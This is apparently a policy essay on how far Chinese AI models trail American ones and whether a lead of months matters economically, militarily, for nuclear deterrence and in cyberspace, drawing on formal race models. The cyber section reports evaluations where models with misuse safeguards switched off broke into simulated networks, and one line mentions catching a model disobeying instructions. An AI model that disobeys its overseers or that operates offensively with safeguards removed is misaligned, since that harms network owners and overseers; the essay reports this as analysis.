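Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power have stayed surprisingly close to them. They keep up partly because ideas spread through releases, papers and hired researchers, as Arbel and Tokson described. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

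Repeating a discovery is cheaper than making it. AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, and a follower can skip some, but not all, of the ones that failed. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spent much more on experiments than on their final training runs.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is probably the biggest help to developers who are behind. About 4 billion tokens, or fragments of words, can be enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to another model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot too. Epoch guesses that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage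 in computing power several times smaller but doesn't remove it.

Copying and distillation can let a follower catch up with the leader, but to overtake it, the follower has to make its own discoveries faster than companies that can afford far more experiments. Epoch doubts this is likely, which would explain why followers have stayed close behind but the leaders have kept their lead. Copying also takes time. Even a company that understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, and the leader would keep advancing during those months.

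Computing power is the main thing holding Chinese companies back. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls China's deficit "large and growing" and attributes it to export controls. The shortage limits how many people a company can serve as well as what it can train. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in July 2026 because it lacked computing power, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*. Epoch thinks the lag is unlikely to shrink much in the next two or three years, but is less sure after that.

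A leader controls some of what helps its followers catch up. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides China's capabilities into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through routes such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. The paper is mostly about what would happen if American companies slowed down, but the division also matters for relative gains. If a good deal of China's progress comes from the United States, then the lag is short partly because the leader hasn't stopped the leaks. A leader that began to worry about relative gains would have a strong reason to stop them, which would make its lead last longer. The optimistic argument therefore can't treat today's lag as fixed, because the lag depends on how worried the leader already is.

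### Models the public can't see

CAISI compares publicly released models, and Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, so neither can fully measure the models companies have in-house. Epoch warns that leading developers of closed models don't always release their most capable ones, which would make its estimates too low.

According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model and gave limited access to it. In June the public got Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller version with nearly the same ECI. If so, about three and a half months passed between the first known internal use and the release of a comparable public model.

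What matters for the true lag is the difference between how long each side waits before releasing:

true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

If American companies wait three and a half months before releasing a model and Chinese companies wait one, a public lag of five months means a true lag of seven and a half. Chinese delays are largely unknown, but scaling01 thinks American companies test for safety much more thoroughly and that this alone could add a month to their delay.

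There is some reason to doubt that the hidden part of the lead is enormous. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Denain, who leads Epoch's insights team, said he didn't think people inside OpenAI and Anthropic were seeing anything specific, unknown to outsiders, that would justify much more alarm. He stressed that he lacked full information. He was discussing how fast AI is speeding up its own development, not China's lag, but a huge private lead would probably have given insiders cause for alarm.

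Holding models back also lengthens the lag itself, since rivals can't train on the outputs of a model they can't use. If American companies kept their best models private for longer, Chinese models would appear to catch up while the true lag grew. scaling01 suspects this is part of what happened with Kimi K3.

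## What a state can do with a lead of a few months

The optimistic argument holds only if converting an AI lead into a practical advantage takes longer than the four to nine months by which China trails the United States. Conversion takes decades in some areas and hours in others, so the argument could hold for factories but not for computer networks.

Even where conversion is slow, the leader may be the only state with the finished product for a few months, so what it could do in that time also matters.

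### Economic power

The best-known argument that states are slow to convert a technological lead into power comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) reports that he uses the histories of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan to argue that technological leadership depends less on inventing technologies than on spreading them widely through an economy and society.

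Ding's theory covers general-purpose technologies, which can improve most industries. Talking to EIG (2024), an American economic policy organisation, he contrasted AI with electric vehicles, which are important but have only one real use, transport. The benefits of a general-purpose technology come slowly because each industry has to find its own uses for it, retrain people and often rebuild its workplaces. In an interview with the South China Morning Post, which *China vs. USA* (2026) reproduces in part, Ding said he expects this process to take decades for AI.

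On that timescale, a lag of months matters little. Suppose two economies each take 20 years to adopt AI fully, at a steady rate, and one starts seven months before the other. While both are adopting it, AI's reach will be about 3 percentage points greater in the leader's economy. If the follower could finish in 15 years instead of 20, it would overtake the leader two years and four months after the leader began.

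In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding therefore proposes that the United States prepare for a "diffusion marathon", with a national strategy for getting AI into use. He writes that national security circles see a sprint, which the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) will win within a few years. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do most mental tasks as well as people can.

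Political leaders may not share Ding's view. His *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024) opens with a 2018 speech in which Xi Jinping, China's leader, spoke of the potential of "disruptive technological innovation" to change history. A government that thinks this way will value a seven-month lead highly, even if Ding is right.

Analysts also disagree about which country is better at spreading AI. In his 2023 Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding said that China was far from a science and technology superpower when judged by its capacity for diffusion. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) claims that China may already be years ahead in using AI in places like factories, ports and hospitals. If so, the United States leads in models while China leads in using them, and neither can be sure which would gain more from a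 deal.

China's shortage of computing power could also slow its adoption of AI. According to *The Myth of the AI Race*, American companies hold roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies hold around 10 percent.

Earlier technologies spread only as people learned how to use them, but AI may be able to do much of the reorganising itself, which would weaken Ding's case. Even if AI spread ten times as fast as in the example, though, adoption would take two years, longer than the 14 months China needed to match GPT-4.

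### Conventional forces

Militaries need equipment as well as software, and equipment can take more than a decade to field. The F-35 fighter is a slow example. The Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to build it in October 2001, and the US Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat in July 2015. Drones take far less time, but they still need testing, mass production and units trained to fight with them.

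In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even brilliant AI wouldn't remove these delays. An AI system might produce a superb design for drone swarms, but building the factories would still take a great many small decisions, and turning the drones into a working force would take thousands more. The people and organisations making those decisions want different things and keep information from each other, and Fearon doubts that more intelligence can fix that. He suspects that the biggest military gains will go to whichever state uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient, and he regards this as mainly a political and organisational problem.

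The leader may still get the new weapon first. Fearon himself points out that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He thinks the first state to exploit AI on the battlefield might similarly seize territory from a state without nuclear weapons, or from a nuclear-armed state that considers the land marginal. Seven months with a better weapon could be long enough to do this.

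New software for existing weapons is a quicker route. Fearon's example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins with AI-improved targeting of American forces in the Western Pacific. China already has the missiles, so it would mainly need to write, test and install the software, which might take months instead of years. The United States could respond by hiding and dispersing its launchers, but Fearon concedes that time lags could matter because the defender needs time to adjust.

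He guesses that AI would favour defenders once more than one state has it, because attackers have to cross open ground while surveillance and firepower improve. If he is right, the dangerous period is when only the leader has the new software, and it lasts for the lag plus the time the follower needs to adapt.

### Nuclear deterrence

The most dramatic fear about a lead in AI is that it would let one state disarm another. Fearon argues that this is very unlikely, and he uses "AGI" loosely enough to include systems far more intelligent than people. His argument goes like this:

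1. Nuclear weapons allow a state to destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its weapons make it quite secure against invasion.
2. To escape this danger, a state with superior AI would need either a strike that eliminated its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.
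3. AI is unlikely to give a state enough confidence that such a strike would work.
4. AI is unlikely to provide a nearly perfect defence, because the rival has too many ways around it.
5. So a state that gets AGI first doesn't gain a sudden ability to conquer a nuclear-armed rival, or to coerce it over its vital interests.

In the third step, the attacker has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons before the rival can use them. Its chance of success depends on how many weapons it must destroy. If the rival has 200 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying them all is 13 percent. At 99.9 percent per weapon, the chance rises to 82 percent, which still leaves almost one chance in five that at least one weapon survives.

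The attacker wouldn't know these percentages. Fearon stresses that nobody can rehearse the full operation against a real enemy, so even a superintelligent system would lack proper data for estimating the chances of success. The rival can also add decoys. A cyberattack on the systems that control the weapons might avoid some of these problems, but its effects would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The rival could also make a cyberattack harder by isolating its control systems more thoroughly from outside networks.

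Fearon notes that missiles can evade defences by changing course unpredictably and travelling among decoys. A state facing a perfect missile shield could also stop relying on missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. A more desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's country in advance. Many of these countermeasures don't require advanced AI.

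Fearon's argument, though not specifically about short leads, is stronger when the lead lasts only months. Even with a flawless plan for a disarming strike, the leading state might need years to build the sensors and missiles to carry it out, and its rival could see some of the buildup.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them, and that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Both points are fair, but they are reasons to be less confident in any forecast, including one that the leader would win. Fearon answers that if AI might do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy could protect against it and there is nothing left to discuss.

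A more serious reply concerns what leaders believe. In a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. In another chapter, Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues likewise say that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

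Fearon accepts much of this. He considers a planned first strike unlikely but sees more danger in a crisis where each side fears the other will strike first. He also expects states to build more weapons if AI weakens their ability to retaliate, and thinks this could be dangerous and expensive. His argument gives a well-informed government good reason not to fear a seven-month lead, but a less informed one might still refuse a deal because of it.

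### Cyber operations

Cyber operations are the hardest case for the argument that short leads dampen competition, because a state can use a new model against a rival's networks as soon as training ends, without first building a factory or retraining an army.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it could find and exploit flaws in software. The model had already found thousands of flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders "a head start". The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in free use of the model.

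Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws separately from its ability to exploit them. On a combined index of about 15 benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation, the model was around seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but they were also spending much more on looking for them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already examined.

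The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a small, weakly defended company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5, from another American company, OpenAI, became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks. Digital Today dates AISI's report on GPT-5.5 to 30 April, about three weeks after Anthropic announced its model.

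AISI then built much harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

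*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes important limits of the test. No human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion, the network was small, its security updates dated from before September, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. This matters for predicting what criminals could do with the public version, but it matters less for states, since a government might persuade or compel a company to give it a version without safeguards.

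A follower takes far longer to catch up than these attacks take to carry out. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models, which were Chinese, trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Four months is still about 190 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run. Real attacks on defended networks would take longer, but they would have to take far longer to outlast the lead.

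The gap in hacking ability can be large too. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably do was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the models of a state four to seven months ahead would handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as its rival's models could.

### Whether access outlasts the lead

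A state that used its lead to break into a rival's networks might still benefit after the rival caught up and fixed the security flaws. It could already have stolen information, which the rival can't take back, or left itself another way in.

Intruders' access to a network can far outlast a lead of seven months. American agencies reported in February 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers working for the Chinese state, had kept access to some infrastructure operators' networks for at least five years. The group did this without a lead in AI, though its case is surely not typical.

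The follower's best hope is to use its new model, once it catches up, to search its networks for anyone who broke in earlier. The leader would then have to hide its access from a model as capable as the one it used to break in, and would use its newer models to do so.

### Whether defenders gain as much

If early access helped defenders as much as attackers, a lead in AI would make the leader safer without necessarily making the follower less safe. Some evidence supports this. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting flaws.

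Three weeks later, however, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to the spread of hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegal access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The two reports may therefore be consistent, with defenders finding new flaws quickly while attackers used AI to exploit old ones that nobody had fixed.

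Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, thinks that for now attackers can make fuller use of AI than defenders can. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, summarises his reasons. An attacker can tell at once whether an attack worked, which is the kind of clear signal that automated systems handle well. Defenders often can't tell whether they have succeeded, and they work on live systems, where a bad fix can do as much damage as an attack. A person therefore has to weigh each step and answer for it, which slows the defence.

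Defenders in the leading state can use the model months before defenders in the rival state can. The rival still gets some protection, because companies in the leading state fix flaws in software used worldwide, including in the rival's government offices. Repairing a flaw in Linux, for example, closes a way into both states' computers.

The leader therefore has to choose, for each flaw, between protecting itself and keeping a way to attack. The companies in Project Glasswing chose protection, but a government could secretly choose to keep a way to attack, so its rival can't take much comfort from the companies' announcements. There is concern in Beijing too. Martin names the Chinese Communist Party's top intelligence official among those who have warned about AI and cybersecurity.

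### When a few months would be decisive

The same lead can be too short for one use and more than long enough for another:

| Use of the lead | Time it takes | Does a lead of four to nine months end first? |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading AI through an economy | Years to decades | Yes |
| Building new weapons | Usually years | Yes, though the leader may still have them first |
| Improving the software of existing weapons | Perhaps months | Unclear |
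| Escaping nuclear retaliation | Probably impossible | The length of the lead makes little difference |
| Breaking into computer networks | Hours in tests, longer in practice | No |

Quick success in cyberspace does not by itself amount to a decisive strategic advantage, which is the ability to get one's way against all other states and keep doing so. Unless a lead of months compounds by speeding up the leader's own AI research, it could become decisive only through an unlikely combination of events.

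The leader would have to get into the systems its rival needs to fight back, including nuclear ones with no connection to outside networks, and disable them for long enough to destroy the rival's weapons or replace its government. It would have to do this with forces it had built before it got the lead. It would also have to deal with every other nuclear power and trust the whole plan without having tested it. Fearon does think that being able to disable an enemy's communications while protecting one's own could greatly help conventional forces in the short run, though he doesn't know whether this is realistic.

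A leader could do serious harm without any of this, by stealing secrets, damaging infrastructure or threatening to do so. Powell's model suggested that short leads would help cooperation most in conflicts that, like this one, are easier to wage, but in cyberspace a cheater can attack before its advantage fades. In the safety exchange, a leader could therefore sensibly tell its rival how it caught a model disobeying instructions, but refuse to share anything that would help the rival find flaws in the leader's software.

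## Whether close technology races become more intense

A race can become more intense even if neither side plans to attack. States may spend more on research because a rival is close, or skip safety tests to save time. Either response would count against the optimistic thesis, because short leads would make competition worse even where no state could convert them into power. Formal models of the two responses differ on when a small lead is dangerous.

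### Spending more after a breakthrough

In *Military Technology Races* (1999), Vally Koubi models two states racing to develop a new weapon. Development takes several stages, and each state sets its research spending according to its position in the race. When one state makes a breakthrough, both increase their spending, and the state that has fallen behind increases it more. If the laggard catches up, the leader intensifies its own effort.

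A simpler race shows part of the reason. Suppose the first state to make three breakthroughs wins, and each breakthrough is equally likely to come from either side. The value of the next breakthrough to a state is its chance of winning if it makes that breakthrough, minus its chance if its rival does.

| Breakthroughs so far | Leader's chance of winning | Value of the next breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
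| 0–0 | 50% (level) | 37.5 points |
| 1–0 | 69% | 37.5 points |
| 1–1 | 50% (level) | 50 points |
| 2–0 | 88% | 25 points |
| 2–1 | 75% | 50 points |
| 2–2 | 50% (level) | 100 points |

When a side trailing 2–1 in breakthroughs catches up, the next breakthrough becomes twice as valuable, so the former leader has good reason to spend more. The next breakthrough becomes less valuable if a leader extends its lead from 1–0 to 2–0, and both sides could then spend less.

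In Koubi's model, the state that is behind in a race doesn't reduce its effort, which makes sense if finishing second is still worth something. A state that builds a missile second still has a missile, whereas a company that loses a patent race may be unable to sell its invention at all. The state is also vulnerable until it has the missile, so it may spend heavily to catch up even with no hope of finishing first.

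Koubi tests the model on the American and Soviet race to build long-range missiles and defences against them, and some of that history fits. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that the US Air Force believed by 1957 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and that the United States built its own rapidly. The United States behaved like the laggard in Koubi's model, although it was not behind. By 1961 it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four. It learned of its mistake that year but still had more than 1,000 by 1965, which is hard to explain by a fear of being behind.

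One pair of rivals can show that Koubi's pattern is possible, but not how common it is. Military budgets also rise for reasons unrelated to a rival's progress, such as domestic politics, and the causes are hard to separate in a single case.

Koubi's model is also harder to apply to a single AI advance than to a long-standing lead. A follower seven months behind may match an advance before extra spending has produced a new data centre, but a state that has been behind for three years has had time to raise its budget.

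### Cutting safety to win

States can also speed up by taking less care. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose article appeared in print in 2024, model two states racing to deploy a powerful but dangerous technology. Each has a research capability x, which reflects things like its wealth and which it can't change during the race. It chooses a level of safety s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race, called y here, is:

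y = x − s

The winner deploys the technology. The technology works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − h if its rival wins safely. Hostility, h, is how much the state minds its rival winning. At h = 0 the state doesn't care who wins, and at h = 1 a safe victory for the rival is as bad as a disaster.

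The state with the better performance is more likely to win, but luck matters too. If the rival's performance is y′, then:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(y − y′)))

Here m is decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0 both sides are equally likely to win, and at very high m the better performer almost always wins.

Suppose two equally capable states both choose a safety level of 0.8, and hostility is 0.9. Each has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.8 from its own victory plus 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 from its rival's, or 0.44 in total. If one state cuts its safety level to 0.7, it gains a performance lead of 0.1.

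| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Expected payoff from cutting safety alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

At a decisiveness of 1, the lead barely improves the state's chances, and the state does better to stay careful. At a decisiveness of 10 or 50, it gains by cutting safety. Its rival has the same incentive, and if both cut safety to 0.7, neither is ahead and each state's expected payoff is only 0.385.

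The states stop cutting safety when neither can gain by changing its own safety level. In the model, equally capable states that know they are equal settle at a level of 2/(mh), capped at 1 (full safety), where m is decisiveness and h is hostility. With hostility at 0.9, the level falls from 1 at a decisiveness of 2 to 0.22 at a decisiveness of 10.

Solving the same equations for unequal states shows how the size of the lead affects the danger. A capability gap of 1 would let the leader take every precaution and still match a rival that took none. With hostility still at 0.9, the chance of disaster is:

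| Decisiveness | Equal capability | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 78% | 53% | 9% |
| 50 | 96% | 51% | Under 1% |

In the two more decisive races, the danger is greatest when the states are level. In the least decisive race, level states take no risks because cutting safety gains them so little. A state that is behind in that race still cuts safety slightly, because it mostly risks a victory it probably wouldn't have won. Narrowing a lead could therefore make a race much more dangerous or slightly less dangerous, depending on how decisive the race is.

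Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests, not only the winner's, can cause a disaster, which seems more realistic for AI. Each state then takes less care, because it bears the full disadvantage of slowing down but gets only part of the benefit in safety. States choose 45 percent less safety than when only the winner's choice matters if they don't know even their own capabilities, hostility is 0.9 and the two sides contribute equally to the danger. This holds only if they were choosing less than the maximum level of safety before.

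### Whether AI is a decisive race

A race is more decisive when a new technology refines an existing one, or when researchers know which steps remain. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to start low and rise as success becomes foreseeable, which they think happened with the atomic bomb between 1939 and 1942.

AI has some features of a decisive race. Each new model builds on the last, and companies can roughly predict the gains from more computing power. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype about rapid progress could increase risk unnecessarily, and cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so those forecasts are less reassuring now.

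But a lead can be decisive only if there is something to win. If Arbel and Tokson are right that military competition in AI has no finish line, a small lead in models decides very little. A small technical lead would also bring little reward if the competition is, as Ding describes it, a marathon to spread the technology widely. An official who thinks the first country to build AGI will dominate the world will see more reason to cut back on safety for the same seven-month lead.

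### Learning that a rival is close

What states know about their own and each other's capabilities also affects how careful they are. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which states know neither side's capability, only their own, or both. Knowing neither is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own, because a state that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell whether cutting safety would help.

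Revealing both sides' capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety sharply to try to win. In the illustration by Emery-Xu and colleagues, revealing capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer when it is lower.

Measurements of the AI lead can do harm or good, depending on how decisive the race is. In a decisive race, a government that believed the disputed July 2026 headline about China erasing America's lead would have had more reason to rush. In a less decisive race, accurate public measurements would help, partly by keeping a laggard from gambling on a mistaken belief that it could win.

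*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that see each other's internal systems only after a delay. In the model, longer secrecy lets a company build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, so it gains more by breaking an agreement to slow down.

### When a laggard gambles

In the race Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, each state chooses its safety level once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead lets states wait and learn, which in some cases makes falling behind more dangerous than being level.

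In the model, each of two states has one of three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state below the top level has a fixed chance of moving up one level, and it can either deploy the technology or wait. If it deploys, it chooses how capable a version to use, up to the limit of its knowledge. The most capable version it can use is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster, because the state understands it less well. At the third level, the technology always works and is completely safe.

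A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −h if it loses, where h is hostility. A disaster gives both states −1. Because h is below 1, both would rather lose than have a disaster. If neither ever deploys the technology, each state's payoff is negative, but better than losing.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why a laggard might gamble by deploying a crude version of the technology early. Suppose winning is worth 0, losing is worth −h and causing a disaster is worth −1. If the laggard waits, it will certainly lose, so waiting is worth −h. If it deploys now, it has a 19 percent chance of winning, an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 70 percent chance of achieving nothing and then losing, so gambling is worth −0.11 − 0.7h. Gambling is better when h is above about 0.37. The laggard therefore waits if h is 0.2, since gambling is worth −0.25 and waiting −0.2, but gambles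 if h is 0.6, since gambling is then worth −0.53 and waiting −0.6.

If the laggard instead catches up before it acts, it understands the technology better and can deploy something just as capable as its crude version but with, say, a 1 percent chance of disaster. It is also as likely as its rival to master the technology first. It no longer needs to risk deploying the crude version, so the danger to both states falls.

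This happens only if the laggard is both hostile and capable enough to have a real chance. According to the summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back until it draws level. In that case, closing the gap increases the danger, because both states may then deploy the technology before mastering it. If hostility is very low, both can wait until they have mastered it, and there is no danger whether the laggard is behind or level.

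A desperate laggard can make the leader reckless too, because the leader may deploy early to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues find similar patterns with more than two states and when a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

The reassuring result depends on the follower gaining understanding as it gains capability. That is doubtful for AI, because distillation can give a follower much of a stronger model's ability without the leader's experience of what goes wrong. The follower could then match the leader's performance while remaining behind in safety, and the danger might not fall at all.

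Sharing safety knowledge can increase the risk of disaster if it makes states more willing to deploy the technology. In one of the paper's illustrations, with hostility set at 0.3, both states hold back when deploying their most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster. Below about 17 percent, they always deploy it. Reducing the danger of each attempt from 21 to 16 percent can therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. In the safety exchange, the leader might teach its rival just enough to make it willing to deploy a system it would otherwise have left alone. Large improvements in safety avoid this problem, and so do small ones if both states were going to deploy the technology anyway.

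### An experiment with people

Some experimental evidence suggests that people who fall behind take more risks, but it is fragile. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played rival companies in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also had a higher immediate payoff, but raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose all their earnings from the task.

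The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference, and players' general taste for risk didn't predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis, players who were behind tended to choose unsafely more often than those who were ahead.

That finding was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It also depended on the players' last choices. Among those who had just made an unsafe choice against a careful opponent, the estimated effect was reversed, with people further ahead playing less safely.

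Players responded more consistently to their opponents' behaviour. When a player was level with an opponent and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the player's odds of choosing unsafely by about 1.8. The players were online volunteers, not governments, but if governments react similarly, one state's visible corner-cutting could matter more than which state is a few months ahead.

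### How hostility and decisiveness change the effect of a lead

The models differ on how dangerous a close race is, partly because they include different alternatives to rushing. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state can't wait to learn more, so two evenly matched rivals in a decisive race have a strong incentive to cut back on safety. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, an evenly matched rival can wait and still have a fair chance of winning safely. A state that is behind has less to gain by waiting, and may rush if it is hostile and capable enough.

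A third model, from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), shows both possibilities in one race. Two states can each pause work on superintelligence or race towards it. Racing gives a state an advantage over a rival that pauses, but a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The model uses the same kind of formula for the chance of winning, with a measure of technological uncertainty that works as the inverse of decisiveness.

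In the fiercest rivalry modelled, with the equivalent of a decisiveness of 10, two level states both race if a catastrophe is as bad as a safe victory is good. If a catastrophe is three times as bad, each state prefers to pause as long as the other does, but will race if the other races. Both pausing and both racing are then stable, and the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause.

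If one state has a lead of 0.2, it has an 88 percent chance of winning when both behave alike. With a catastrophe still three times as bad as victory is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races, whatever the other does. The lead makes the leader more careful but rules out a stable pause by both. For two level states, halving decisiveness makes a joint pause easier to sustain, because the catastrophe then has to be only 0.8 times as bad as victory is good, compared with 1.6 times before.

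Hostility in these models closely resembles k, the weight a state puts on relative gains. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) values a state's position as its own capability minus a rivalry weight times its rival's capability. Dividing Grieco's formula by 1 + k gives the same form, V − [k/(1 + k)]W, with k/(1 + k) as the rivalry weight. This weight is one half when k is 1 and approaches 1 as k grows.

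The paper argues that any rivalry of this kind reduces safety to the minimum. But its formula for a state's security leaves out the harm a disaster would do. Because safety slows progress, even a state with no rivalry would skip it under this formula. The formula therefore can't show how much of the danger comes from hostility.

Emery-Xu and colleagues do include that cost, and hostility then has a large effect on how much safety states choose. At a decisiveness of 5, two evenly matched states choose a safety level of 0.44 when hostility is 0.9 and take every precaution when it is 0.3.

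This leaves some room for the optimistic argument. A "short lead" can mean either a close race or a short-lived victory. If both states believe the winner will soon lose its advantage, they have less reason to mind losing, so hostility falls and even a close race can be calm. If they believe the winner will stay ahead for good, hostility is high and a close race may be very dangerous. A seven-month lag is compatible with either belief.

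### What the models leave out

Emery-Xu et al. and Roussel et al. measure a lead by the gap in capability at one moment, while Stafford et al. use levels of knowledge. None of these models measures a lead in months, so their predictions can change as AI progress speeds up, even if the lag stays at seven months.

They also assume that the race has only one victory that matters. Roussel and colleagues note that a losing state might still build its own superintelligence, which would add to the danger and change what each side should do. American and Chinese companies keep releasing new models, and a government can revise its plans after each release. A state that cuts safety to win one round might find that a more careful rival has caught up by the next.

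*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, they put more of it into speed, and the chance of catastrophe rises. A contest between two countries may therefore be more reckless than a two-player model suggests, because several companies in each country are also racing one another.

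Stafford and colleagues give each state a fixed chance of learning more, whatever its rival does. Their model therefore leaves out how a leader's releases help its followers. That help might discourage a leader from rushing a release, though not from rushing development in private.

States also have options that these models don't include. They can bargain; *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), for instance, proposes sharing discoveries in return for restraint. A state that fears losing can also attack its rival's programme instead of trying to outrun it.

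## Preventive attack when a lead is about to close

Wars destroy lives and wealth, so two states that end up fighting would both have been better off agreeing beforehand to roughly the division the war produced. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave two main reasons why states sometimes fail to do this. One is that states know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and have reasons to bluff. The other is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because both sides know that one of them will have reason to break it once it is stronger.

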